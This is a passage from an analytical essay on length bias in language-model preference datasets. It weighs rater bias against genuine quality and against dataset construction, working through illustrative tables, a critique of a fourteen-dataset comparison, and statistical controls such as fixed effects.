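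These are averages, and individual edits varied widely. The standard deviation of the change in length for general prompts was 758 characters, so editors must often have cut or added a lot. Improving a middling general answer seems about as likely to shorten it as to lengthen it, whereas improving code usually lengthens it. A single chosen-longer rate for a dataset that mixes the two would hide this difference.

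However, the standard behind the increase for code is not entirely neutral. Wang and colleagues encouraged the people who gave feedback on code to say whether it had enough comments, and gave a similar instruction to the raters who compared code for HelpSteer3-Preference. A rater who follows that instruction and chooses the longer, better-commented program is applying a preference for length that the dataset's publisher asked for. A user who only wants to paste the code and run it may not share that preference.

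The editing also shows how effort can link length to quality. Some editors ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought best. Among 3,274 responses that had both a bad edit of this kind and a later one that followed the feedback, the bad edits shortened the response by 122 characters on average and the good ones lengthened it by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that the careless editors preferred cutting because deleting text is easier than writing it. Someone comparing the two edits would tend to choose the longer one, usually correctly.

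### How much of the link is earned

Singhal and colleagues, whose experiments raised much of the suspicion about length, acknowledge at the outset that length is not necessarily a spurious signal, meaning one that predicts what people choose without reflecting quality. The evidence from HelpSteer and the edited code supports this. Good raters would probably choose longer responses somewhat more often than shorter ones on ordinary prompts, so a chosen-longer rate above 50% is not by itself a reason to doubt them.

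This argument doesn't show that quality explains the whole correlation between length and preference. If the longer response is better in 55% of pairs and raters choose it in 60%, quality explains only half of the excess over 50%. Applying the argument to a particular dataset requires knowing how often the longer response is better, and the HelpSteer scores can't establish this because the same raters judged correctness and helpfulness. If a long, confident answer impressed them, they may have given it higher scores on both, and the correlation between verbosity and correctness would then hide a bias.

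Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because a program can check the final answer. Li and colleagues found mixed results on such problems. Longer reasoning slightly raised the chance of a correct solution, but the model they discouraged from writing at length scored higher, so much of the original length was not helping. Medical answers can also be checked against a standard independent of the rater, and in *Preferred, Not Safer* the answers people preferred were longer but no safer.

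## The case that the pairs were built to come out this way

The publisher of a preference dataset chooses which two responses a rater compares. After the rating, the publisher may discard some pairs, combine the rest with other datasets, or replace one of the responses. Any of these steps can put the longer response on the chosen side more often than the shorter one, even if the raters ignore length, and some datasets don't use raters at all.

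### Two generators and raters who ignore length

Suppose a publisher collects answers to 1,000 prompts from a strong, wordy language model and a weak, terse one. The strong model's answer is longer in 90% of the pairs. Raters choose the strong model's answer 70% of the time because it gets more facts right. They choose it at the same rate whether it is longer or shorter, so length has no effect on their choices.

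| | Raters chose the strong model | Raters chose the weak model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model's answer is longer | 630 | 270 | 900 |
| Strong model's answer is shorter | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The chosen response is the longer one in the 630 pairs that the strong model won with a longer answer, and in the 30 pairs that the weak model won with a longer answer. That makes 660 pairs out of 1,000, a chosen-longer rate of 66%:

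0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

The model that wrote each response is the confounder in these pairs. Many datasets also contain pairs in which one model wrote both responses. If raters ignore length, the longer response wins in 50% of those pairs. Adding 1,000 of them to the 1,000 pairs above gives 2,000 pairs, and the longer response wins in 1,160 of these, or 58%.

That is about the size of the figures people quote. Only about 36% of the pairs would have to come from two such models to produce the 55.7% that Singhal and colleagues found for WebGPT's human labels, and about 61% to produce the 59.7% on Arena. The 90% and the 70% are invented, so this doesn't show that either dataset came about this way. But the mechanism can produce an effect large enough to matter, and Arena pairs different models by design.

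The result depends heavily on the two models:

| Strong model's answer is longer in | Raters choose the strong model in | Chosen-longer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of pairs | 90% of pairs | 82% |
| 90% | 70% | 66% |
| 60% | 70% | 54% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 10% | 70% | 34% |

In the last row, the stronger model writes the shorter answers. The raters are as indifferent to length as before, but a reader of the dataset would conclude that they dislike long answers. Something like this may happen when the weak model rambles, as *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* suggests its own weak model might.

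This explanation is easy to confuse with the argument that longer responses are often better. If the raters are accurate, the longer response is better in 66% of these pairs, but not because of the extra words. Cutting the lines that let a program handle a day without orders makes the program worse, whereas the strong model in this example would win 70% of its pairs with short answers too. A developer who wants shorter answers could have them without losing quality, but could not learn this from the chosen-longer rate.

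Someone who knows which model wrote each response can look for the difference by checking whether the strong model wins as often when its answer is the shorter one. This check needs a lot of data. Only 100 of the 1,000 pairs are of that kind, and with so few, the measured win rate is typically off by four or five percentage points by chance. Comparing responses from the same model avoids the problem, but this can't be done with a dataset that contains only texts and labels.

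### When the label does not come from a comparison

Some publishers replace one side of a pair after the raters have finished. Suppose a rater compares two answers about a lost passport, one of 40 words and one of 45, and chooses the 40-word answer. The publisher then asks a stronger model for a better answer and puts its 180-word response in the chosen slot. In the released pair, a 180-word response is marked as preferred over a 45-word one, although the rater chose the shorter of the two answers they saw and never saw the 180-word one.

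Human editing has a similar effect. The editors who improved model responses for HelpSteer3 made coding answers about 35% longer on average. If a publisher paired each edited coding answer with its original and marked the edited one as chosen, the chosen response would usually be longer, even though no one had been asked to compare the two.

Publishers can also pair human text with machine text and label each response by its source. If experts write 300 words on a question and a model writes 200, a dataset that treats every expert answer as chosen will have chosen responses that are 100 words longer on average. If the publisher treats the model's answers as chosen instead, the chosen responses will be 100 words shorter. Either way, the gap reflects how much experts and models write. When experts wrote most of the chosen responses, as in the dataset behind *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment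 Data*, the length gap is therefore weak evidence of what raters like.

In other datasets a program chooses the preferred response. If the program is a reward model, it may favour length much more than the raters did, as Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT model did. That model's scores have a correlation of 0.72 with length. By the bell-curve conversion used above for HelpSteer, this means it gives the longer of two answers the higher score about 76% of the time, whereas the human labels favour the longer answer 55.7% of the time. If a publisher used such a model to label new pairs, the chosen response would be the longer one in roughly 76% of them, and treating those labels as human preferences would overstate the raters' lean towards length more than fourfold.

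AI raters do not match human choices exactly either. Hu and colleagues repeated their test with concise and detailed answers written by two open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B. People and GPT-4 judged each set against GPT-4's ordinary answers. The table gives the share of comparisons that each kind of answer won.

| Writer of the answers | Concise, human raters | Concise, GPT-4 as rater | Detailed, human raters | Detailed, GPT-4 as rater |
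|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.8% | 16.0% | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama3-70B | 5.7% | 11.1% | 46.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 9.2% | 13.2% | 45.5% | 42.7% |

GPT-4 chose the concise answers more often than people did in all three cases, so a stronger preference for length can't fully explain its choices. It chose the detailed answers more often than people did in two cases and less often in the third. GPT-4 and people differed by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The human labels on WebGPT exceed 50% by only 5.7 points, so replacing people with an AI rater could plausibly double that excess or remove most of it.

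Hu and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 and people disagreed. The prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4 preferred a long, redundant answer, while people preferred a more concise one. A dataset with GPT-4's labels would record the long answer as chosen.

### Selecting, discarding and pooling

A common way to turn several scored responses to a prompt into a preference pair is to mark the highest-scoring response as chosen and pick one of the others at random as rejected. Suppose four models answer every prompt. One always writes the longest answer, and the other three write shorter answers of about the same length. If the wordy model gets the highest score on 55% of prompts, the chosen response is longer in all of those pairs. On the other 45%, a terse model's answer is chosen. A third of the time, the rejected answer is the wordy model's, so the chosen one is shorter.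 The rest of the time, the rejected answer comes from another terse model, and the chosen one is longer in about half the cases. The chosen response is therefore longer in a third of these pairs, which adds 15 percentage points and brings the overall rate to 70%. If the wordy model had scored highest on only a quarter of the prompts, as it would by chance, the rate would have been 50%.

Most of that 70% comes from the difference between the models, but selecting the top response also adds a little. If length and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.195, as in HelpSteer, and both again follow bell curves, the chosen response is longer in about 56% of random pairs. This rises to about 58% when the best of four responses is paired with a random other one, and to about 61% when the best is paired with the worst. The scores are the same in all three cases, but selecting by score produces pairs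 that are further apart in score, which makes a weak link between score and length easier to see.

Discarding ties and narrow wins can have the same effect. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 pairs are near-ties in which the longer response wins half the time, and the other 600 are clear wins, 60% of them for the longer response. The chosen-longer rate is then 56%. A publisher who drops the near-ties to get cleaner labels raises it to 60% without changing any judgments. Clear wins may well favour the longer response, because a refusal or a half-finished answer tends to be short and to lose clearly.

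The raters' instructions can add to this. For example, raters for HelpSteer2-Preference were told to choose the shorter response in a tie. Those choices would usually be slight preferences, so filtering out slight preferences would remove many of the pairs that the shorter response had won. But if most slight preferences were for a response with one more example, the filter would instead lower the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer.

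The publisher's mixture of prompts also affects how often the chosen response is longer. A prompt that needs a long answer does not by itself favour the longer response, because it lengthens both responses in the pair. But the chosen-longer rate for the whole dataset is an average of the rates for each kind of prompt, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind, so it changes with the mixture. If the longer response wins 70% of coding pairs and 50% of chat pairs, a dataset with 20% coding pairs and 80% chat pairs has a chosen-longer rate of 54%, and one with 60% coding and 40% chat has a rate of 62%, even if the same people rated both.

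The mean length gap is even more sensitive to the mixture, because some prompts get much longer answers than others. If a dataset has 800 chat pairs in which the chosen response is 10 words shorter on average, and 200 coding pairs in which it is 100 words longer, the mean gap is +12 words, even though raters tended to choose the shorter response in four fifths of the pairs.

### Fourteen datasets

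These mechanisms are relevant to a figure in Hu and colleagues' paper that compares the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in 14 preference datasets popular with developers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Chosen responses are generally longer, which Hu and colleagues describe in the caption as "indicating a length bias in human preference labeling". They offer the figure as evidence for their suggestion that length bias begins with raters' preference for detail.

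The caption is true only if people did the labelling. The table below sets out what the descriptions in the paper's appendix establish about each dataset. The Helpsteer entry also draws on Nvidia's account of how it collected the ratings.

| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Who or what labelled them | Did a person compare the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnthropicHH | GPT-4 wrote the chosen ones | Original labels, with the chosen text replaced | No |
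| HC3 | Human experts and ChatGPT | No labelling described | No comparison described |
| SHP | People on Reddit | "Human preferences"; method not stated | Not stated |
| WebgptCom | Models from the WebGPT project | People | Yes |
| Helpsteer | One language model | People, scoring one response at a time | No |
| Preference 700K | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| PreMix | Not stated (several datasets combined) | Not stated | Not stated |
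| Ultrafeedback | Not stated | Average ratings; rater not stated | Not stated |
| Argilla | Not stated | Scores; rater not stated | Not stated |
| Lmsys | Language models on Arena | Visitors to Arena | Yes |
| Policy1.4b | A small Pythia language model | A reward model | No |
| Prometheus2 | Not stated | Scores; rater not stated | Not stated |
| Combined | Not stated (several datasets combined) | Not stated | Not stated |
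| ElixLatent | Not stated, though GPT-4 was involved | Not stated | Not stated |

Only two of the fourteen datasets are clearly based on people comparing the two responses. Three clearly are not, HC3 has no described comparison, and the descriptions of the other eight are unclear on this point. Some of those eight may contain human comparisons, but until someone shows that they do, their length gaps are not evidence about human labelling.

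Each of the three clear cases matches a mechanism above. According to the description of AnthropicHH, "golden" answers from GPT-4 replaced the responses that had originally won, while the rejected responses stayed. A person chose another answer over each rejected response, but that answer is no longer in the dataset.

Helpsteer began as ratings of single responses, and a later conversion turned the ratings into pairs. The converted set has 37,131 examples, nearly four for each of the roughly 10,000 prompts in the original. With up to four responses per prompt, a response that outscored the other three would be chosen in three pairs, and its length would count three times.

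Policy1.4b is the dataset furthest removed from any rater. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote its answers, and a reward model supplied the judgments treated as correct. Hugging Face's *pythia 1.4b sft policy* appears to describe the model that wrote the answers. The model belongs to a study of overoptimization, in which training raises a language model's scores from a reward model while the real quality of its answers falls. Such experiments typically need a stand-in for true preferences that can easily judge any number of answers, which would explain why a reward model did the labelling. A length gap in such a dataset shows which answers the reward model scores higher.

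HC3 collects human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, and its stated purpose is to compare the two kinds of writing. Someone had to label one source "chosen" and the other "rejected" before their lengths could be reported that way. The description does not specify which source was labeled "chosen", and swapping the labels would reverse the length gap.

In their appendix, Hu and colleagues describe the Policy1.4b dataset under the heading Lmsys, and they print the same text under Policy1.4b as under Prometheus2. The descriptions seem to have slipped by one entry, and the description of Lmsys, one of the two datasets that best support the caption, is missing. The Lmsys row of the table is based on the name of the linked repository, which refers to human preferences from Arena.

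The fourteen datasets are also weaker evidence than fourteen independent datasets would be. Ultrafeedback and Argilla link to repositories with almost the same name, and Hu and colleagues describe both as cleaned versions of one original dataset, so they may contain the same data. PreMix and Combined are certainly mixtures, and Preference 700K is large enough to be one, so all three could contain other datasets on the list. If the chosen responses in one original dataset are unusually long, that dataset could account for several of the gaps in the figure.

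Hu and colleagues back up the figure with the scores that ten reward models gave to concise, ordinary and detailed answers. Those scores are not independent of the datasets, because one of the models was trained on UltraFeedback and two others on the WebGPT comparisons. If a publisher assembled the pairs in a way that linked length to preference, a reward model trained on them would learn that link, and its scores would then appear to confirm it.

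Hu and colleagues fairly caution that length alone does not explain human preference, but this caveat rests on the assumption that people judged the pairs. The table raises the question of whether they did, since a dataset whose labels come from a reward model or from a substitution by GPT-4 does not record human judgments of its pairs.

The figure's remaining evidence is the human labels from WebGPT and Arena, which others have measured separately. Those labels do correlate with length, but the other twelve datasets do not make it any more certain that raters caused the correlation.

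### A dataset with almost no gap

The AnthropicHH dataset's name suggests that it combines GPT-4's answers with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. *Preference learning in shades of gray* reports a gap of only 16 characters in HH-RLHF, which holds 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs. Chosen entries there have a mean length of 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and the medians are nearly as close, at 739 and 716. If the name is accurate, the raters' decisions are the same in both datasets, and any additional gap in the GPT-4 version comes from GPT-4's writing.

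The small length gap in the original HH-RLHF does not show that its raters are free of length bias, just as a large gap would not show that they are biased.

The gap may look small partly because the chosen and rejected entries share text. In the sample rows in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, each entry holds the whole conversation, and the two entries are identical up to the last reply. If the averages of 956 and 940 characters cover whole entries, which is unclear from the paper, most of those characters may be shared. Shared text doesn't change the 16-character difference, but it makes the difference smaller as a percentage. Sixteen characters is less than 2% of 940, but it would be 8% of the final replies, which the raters were choosing between, if those averaged 200 characters.

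An average length gap near zero can also result from large gaps in opposite directions. In one of the sample rows, a user who asked for pranks with a pen complains that some of the suggestions don't involve pens. The 22-word chosen reply insists that they all do, while the 43-word rejected reply offers a new prank that does use a pen. In another row, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The 50-word chosen reply suggests deep breaths or mindfulness, and the 20-word rejected reply says it is glad that the user enjoys alcohol. The chosen reply is 21 words shorter in the first pair and 30 words longer in the second, so the chosen replies are 4.5 words longer on average.

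HH-RLHF in particular may contain opposite tendencies on length because its labels reflect two different judgments. AIKosh's *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, an entry in the Indian government's dataset catalogue, describes the labels as marking which response is more helpful or more harmless. A more helpful reply often contains more, while the more harmless reply to a dangerous request may be a brief refusal. Suppose half the pairs are of each kind, and chosen replies are 40 characters longer in the helpfulness pairs but 8 characters shorter in the harmlessness pairs. The overall gap is (40 − 8)/2, or 16 characters. Raters could then be overrating length in one half of the data and underrating it in the other.

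The raters may also have had little opportunity to show a bias. *Preference learning in shades of gray* reports that most of the length differences between paired entries are close to zero, with a few much larger ones. If every pair differed by 16 characters and the raters always chose the longer reply, the mean gap would be only 16 characters, even though the chosen-longer rate would be 100%. The long tails in the real data rule out that exact case, but a reader who saw only the mean gap could not rule it out.

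Experiments in *Preference learning in shades of gray* suggest that length still carries information about the choices in HH-RLHF. With only the text, the best of the paper's ten models scored 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding response length as a separate number raised the score to 0.77 and the share of pairs ranked correctly from 72% to 75%. Adding a toxicity score helped more, raising ROC-AUC to 0.80. The paper calls the length-related bias modest but consistent. The word "bias" is premature without an outside standard of quality, since the improvement could also come from longer replies that deserved to win, or from differences between the models that wrote them.

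## Why the raw figure fits all three explanations

The chosen-longer rate depends on both the response pairs and the raters, so careful raters and badly biased ones can produce the same rate. We can separate the two effects if someone who took no part in the rating marks the better response in every pair, using an outside standard.

### Splitting the rate

Take only the pairs in which one response is longer, one response is better by the outside standard, and the rater picked a side. A rater who chose the longer response either recognised that it was better or failed to notice that the shorter one was. The chosen-longer rate, C, adds up the two possibilities:

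C = p × a_L + (1 − p) × (1 − a_S)

Here p is the better-longer share, the share of pairs in which the better response is also the longer one. Raters pick the better response in a fraction a_L of those pairs, so p × a_L is the share of all pairs in which they correctly chose the longer response. In the other 1 − p of the pairs, the better response is shorter. Raters miss it in a fraction 1 − a_S of those pairs, so the second product, (1 − p) × (1 − a_S), is the share of all pairs in which they wrongly chose the longer response.

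The formula leaves out ties in length, in quality and in the rater's verdict, so C can differ from the rate for the whole dataset. Ties in quality are useful because quality cannot explain a preference for longer responses in them. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested AI raters on pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties, and all of the AI raters preferred the longer answer. However, a person may call a tie because they missed a real difference in quality, so quality could still explain some of that preference.

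Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct for faulty medical tests. There, p is the share of people who have a disease, a_L is the chance that the test detects it, and a_S is the chance that the test clears a healthy person. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a health study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. An earlier check of the test had put a_L at 94.1% and a_S at 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimated true share of only 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, largely because the check included just 32 people without HIV. A chosen-longer rate published on its own is like the 5.3% without the test's error rates.

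### Equal rates from different raters

Three invented datasets contain 2,000 pairs each. One consists of how-to answers, and its raters have no length bias. The raters of the other two have the same strong length bias.

| | How-to answers | Chat answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response is the longer one (p) | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Accuracy when the better response is longer (a_L) | 80% | 95% | 95% |
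| Accuracy when the better response is shorter (a_S) | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| Pairs in which raters rightly chose the longer response | 1,200 | 950 | 475 |
| Pairs in which raters wrongly chose the longer response | 100 | 350 | 525 |
| Chosen-longer rate (C) | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| All mistakes | 400 | 400 | 550 |

The how-to answers and the chat answers both have a chosen-longer rate of 65%. The how-to raters are right 80% of the time whichever response is longer, while the chat raters are 30 points less accurate when the better response is the shorter one. Both groups make 400 mistakes, so the difference appears only when the mistakes are separated by which response the rater chose. The chat raters wrongly chose the longer response 350 times and the shorter one 50 times, while the how-to raters wrongly chose the longer response 100 times and the shorter one 300 times.

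The summary raters are exactly as biased as the chat raters, but their chosen-longer rate is 50%. A reader who assumes that neutral raters have a rate of 50% would conclude that the summary raters are unbiased, although they chose the longer response in 525 of their 550 mistakes. Watts and colleagues make the same assumption when they call a win fraction above 0.5 a bias towards length.

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* explains why the benchmark is wrong. The paper takes its measure of bias from research on fairness, where a common test is whether each group receives a given decision equally often. That test makes sense for gender or race, which should not affect the outcome, but length should sometimes affect a judgment of quality. The paper therefore compares error rates, using human choices as the standard. In the notation used here, its measure is a_L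 − a_S.

The how-to answers can illustrate either of the explanations that don't involve rater bias, since the formula doesn't depend on why p has the value it does. The better response may be longer in 75% of pairs because the extra words help, or because the publisher paired a strong, wordy model with a weak, terse one. If the publisher replaced the chosen responses after the rating, the formula still gives the right total, but a_L and a_S then reflect the publisher's substitutions as well as the raters' choices.

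### How much bias a given rate allows

Rearranging the formula separates the raters' lean from the rest:

2C − 1 = (a_L − a_S) + (2p − 1) × (a_L + a_S − 1)

The left side is the share of pairs in which raters chose the longer response minus the share in which they chose the shorter. On the right, a_L − a_S is the gap in accuracy. The remaining product is large when the longer response is usually the better one and raters are good at recognising which is better. The sum is 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for the how-to answers, 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 for the chat answers, and 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0 for the summaries.

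Real figures leave as much room. The human labels from WebGPT have a chosen-longer rate of 55.7%, so the left side is 0.114. If the average of a_L and a_S is 80%, the gap in accuracy depends on p as follows:

| Better response is the longer one (p) | Gap in accuracy (a_L − a_S) |
|---|---|
| 40% | +23.4 points |
| 50% | +11.4 points |
| 60% | −0.6 points |
| 70% | −12.6 points |

If the longer response is better in 60% of the WebGPT pairs, raters with this accuracy show almost no length bias. If it is better in 70%, they are less accurate when the better response is the longer one, which would suggest a bias towards short answers.

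More accurate raters can also produce a higher chosen-longer rate. Suppose again that the longer response is better in 75% of pairs and that the raters have no length bias. Raters who choose at random pick the longer response 50% of the time. Raters with 60% accuracy pick it 55% of the time, those with 80% accuracy 65%, and perfect raters 75%. A publisher who replaces casual visitors with well-trained experts could therefore see the rate rise and mistakenly conclude that the experts are more biased towards length. The rate rises with accuracy if the longer response is better in more than half of pairs, and falls if it is better in fewer than half.

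The rate does rule out some combinations of p, a_L and a_S. When a_L and a_S are equal and p is above 50%, C can't exceed p, because even perfect raters would choose the longer response in only a fraction p of pairs. Unbiased raters can therefore produce a rate of 65% only if the longer response is better in at least 65% of pairs and the raters are right at least 65% of the time. If an independent check put p at 55% for a dataset with that rate, a_L would have to be higher than a_S.

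A dataset in which the better response is nearly always longer gives hardly any information about a_S. *JudgmentBench* (2026) built its outputs to differ in quality, and the better output was also longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons. Human raters picked the better output 66.9% of the time, so they must have picked the longer one about 67% of the time. Raters who judged only length, but did so inconsistently, could have produced the same rate. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of AI raters, includes 25 pairs that each match a full answer with a copy deliberately cut to about 40% of its length. Three of the AI raters preferred the full answer in 100%, 88% and 100% of these pairs, but the study points out that an AI rater should prefer the full answer whether it judges only length or judges quality.

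### Accuracy gaps without a length bias

The quantity a_L − a_S measures bias only if differences in quality are equally easy to see whether the better response is the longer or the shorter one. This condition can easily fail. For example, a one-line refusal is obviously worse than a full answer, but when the shorter response is better, the longer one may contain a single wrong figure in its fifth paragraph, which raters can miss even if they have no bias towards length.

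In the next table, raters who ignore length pick the better response 95% of the time when the gap in quality is obvious and 60% of the time when it is subtle. Raters who favour length are more accurate when the better response is longer.

| Raters | Better response | Pairs with an obvious gap | Accuracy, obvious gaps | Accuracy, subtle gaps | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore length | Longer | 80% | 95% | 60% | 88% |
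| Ignore length | Shorter | 20% | 95% | 60% | 67% |
| Favour length | Longer | 40% | 95% | 70% | 80% |
| Favour length | Shorter | 75% | 90% | 50% | 80% |

For the raters who ignore length, a_L − a_S is 21 points, all of which comes from the mixture of easy and hard pairs. For the raters who favour length, it is zero. Their bias towards length is 5 points on obvious gaps and 20 points on subtle ones, but the pairs in which the shorter response is better happen to be easier, which offsets the bias.

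Tests for discrimination have a similar problem. An outcome test compares how often decisions turn out well in different groups. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the test suggests that the lender approved only exceptionally good minority applicants. But suppose a lender approves everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. If most approved applicants in one town have a 99% chance and most in another have a 92% chance, the repayment rates will differ even though the lender applied the same rule to both. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that differences in error rates between groups reveal more about how risk varies within groups than about the quality of the decisions. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) develops a test that estimates the decision rule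 and the spread of risk together. It applies this test to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and finds that the simpler outcome test can mislead in practice.

The equivalent for preference pairs is to estimate how hard each pair is, which depends on noise as well as on the size of the quality gap. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) modifies the Bradley-Terry rule by dividing the quality gap by a noise scale that can differ from prompt to prompt. With a gap of 2, the better response has an 88% chance of being chosen if the noise scale is 1, and a 73% chance if it is 2. If prompts where the shorter response is better also tend to be vaguer, a_S will be lower than a_L even when the quality gaps are the same size.

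Another approach is to construct pairs that are equally hard. *One Bias After Another* does this for reward models with school mathematics problems. For each problem, it pairs the same incorrect answer, 184 words long on average, with a correct answer of about 171 words and with a wordier version of that correct answer, about 477 words long. The mathematics is the same in both comparisons, so a change in accuracy suggests an effect of length. An older reward model did no better than chance with the ordinary correct answer but usually preferred the wordy one to the incorrect answer. Several newer models were less accurate when the correct answer was wordy. The match isn't perfect, since the longer solution might also be clearer, but these pairs are much closer to equal difficulty than naturally occurring ones.

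Even with equal difficulty, a single gap in accuracy can hide opposite tendencies. For example, raters might overrate slightly longer responses and underrate much longer ones. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* acknowledges that its measure can't detect such patterns, and recommends also plotting agreement against the difference in length.

### Leaving quality out of a regression

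Researchers often use regression instead of sorting pairs into two groups. A regression estimates how much the strength of a preference changes with each of several measurements. Suppose that the strength of a rater's preference for one response over the other, S, follows

S = b × L + Q + noise

where L is the difference in length, in hundreds of words, and Q is the difference in quality, in units that each move S by one point. The length effect is b. Suppose also that longer responses are better on average, by g units of quality per hundred extra words. A regression of S on length alone then gives a coefficient of

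b + g

This is the standard formula for omitted-variable bias. The coefficient is 0.4 if g = 0.4 and raters ignore length, and also if g = 0 and raters add 0.4 points for every hundred words regardless of content. The formula is exact for a graded preference like this one and approximate for a simple choice between two responses.

The obvious remedy is to add a measure of quality to the regression. If the measure is exact, the coefficient falls to b. If it is noisy, it removes only part of the excess. Pei, Pischke and Schwandt (2018), in *Poorly Measured Confounders Are More Useful on the Left*, give a formula which in this notation makes the length coefficient

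b + (1 − r) × g

Here r is the share of the measure's variance, among pairs with the same difference in length, that reflects true quality. If r is 0.5, g is 0.4 and b is zero, adding the measure lowers the coefficient from 0.4 to 0.2, because half of g remains. A researcher might conclude that quality explains half of the link with length and bias the other half, even though quality explains all of it.

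The same two coefficients, 0.4 before the control and 0.2 after it, fit very different raters:

| Share of the measure that is true quality (r) | Quality per hundred extra words (g) | Length effect (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The estimate of b therefore depends on r, so a researcher who does not know r cannot tell whether raters like length, ignore it or dislike it.

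*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the correlation between the two was 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. When Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times, controlling for the ratings still left a spurious link in 92% of the runs.

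Larger datasets make such false findings more likely, because a regression with more data can detect a smaller leftover link. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, with 30,000 observations, modest correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, the chance of a false finding is 25% instead of the intended 5%. With a reliability of 0.4, it is 76%. Simulations in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) show that the bias left by a noisy control stays the same as the sample grows. A statistically significant length coefficient in 155,577 Arena pairs would therefore be weak evidence of length bias unless the measure of quality were very good.

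A measure can also be good overall and still poor for this purpose. Suppose 80% of its variance is true quality and the rest is noise. If length and quality are unrelated, r is 0.8. If length accounts for three quarters of the variation in quality, only a quarter of that variation remains among pairs with the same difference in length, while the noise is unchanged, so r falls to 0.5. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (Dalal, Horng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in research on smoking. Poverty predicts smoking much better in American survey data from 2015–16 than in data from 1971–74, so recent estimates that use a poverty index to adjust for social disadvantage are more exposed to whatever the index misses. Regression controls for quality are likewise weakest in datasets where longer responses are most consistently better.

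These formulas assume that errors in the quality measure are unrelated to length. That assumption is doubtful if the same raters supply both the choices and the quality scores. Suppose length adds b points per hundred words to their scores, as it does to their choices, and the scores are otherwise exact. The scores then predict the choices perfectly, and the length coefficient is zero however large b is.

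Measures computed from the text avoid this problem but may capture quality poorly. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) enters length and unique content as separate predictors, and uses a program to estimate how much of one response's meaning is missing from the other. This distinguishes new material from repetition, but it counts false claims as unique content along with true ones. With crude measures, length can look important merely because it picks up quality that they miss. That is one possible explanation for the finding of Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, that length and other features were at least as strongly associated with ratings as text-based stand-ins for qualities such as factuality.

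### What to measure besides length

The most useful addition is a judgment of which response is better, made for a random sample of pairs by someone other than the original raters and without regard to length. An expert who checked 200 pairs from each of two invented datasets above would expect to find these results:

| | How-to answers | Chat answers |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 150 pairs, 30 mistakes | 100 pairs, 5 mistakes |
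| Shorter response is better | 50 pairs, 10 mistakes | 100 pairs, 35 mistakes |

In both samples, the chosen response is longer in 65% of pairs and the raters made 40 mistakes. Their error rate is the same in both rows for the how-to answers, but for the chat answers it is seven times as high in the lower row as in the upper row.

The expert should also record how large each difference in quality is, so that pairs of similar difficulty can be compared. If a second expert independently scores the same responses, their agreement on pairs with similar differences in length gives an estimate of r. Even noisy scores can show whether longer responses are better on average. Pei and colleagues point out that a regression with a noisy outcome, here quality regressed on length, still estimates g without bias if the noise is unrelated to length.

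None of these measurements explains why the longer response is better as often as it is. Explaining this requires a record of which generator wrote each response and which prompt it answered.

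## What remains when prompt, rater and generator are held fixed

PRISM, a public dataset collected from crowdworkers in late 2023, includes the prompt, rater and generator for each rating. Each participant typed a prompt, up to four of 21 language models answered it, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. An analyst can compare answers that share a prompt, a rater or a generator without collecting new ratings. Each such comparison removes some confounders but not others.

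### What each control removes

The simplest control is to compare answers to the same prompt that were scored by the same rater. If one participant asks for recipes, gets answers of about 300 words and rates them around 80, while another asks trivia questions, gets answers of about 30 words and rates them around 50, longer answers will have higher ratings overall even if neither participant cares about length. Subtracting each conversation's average rating and average length from the rating and length of each answer in it removes this link. Statisticians call this a fixed effect for the conversation. A preference pair doesn't need this adjustment, because its two responses already share a prompt and, usually, a rater.

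A fixed effect for the generator gives each model its own average rating, so the regression attributes a strong, wordy model's usual advantage to the model rather than to its word count. It does not account for advantages that vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose model X beats model Y by 20 points on coding prompts, where X writes 100 words more, and loses by 20 points on chat prompts, where X writes 100 words less. With equal numbers of coding and chat prompts, the two models have the same average rating and the same average length, so adding fixed effects for them changes nothing. The regression still estimates that every 100 extra words adds 20 points, even if the raters ignore length.

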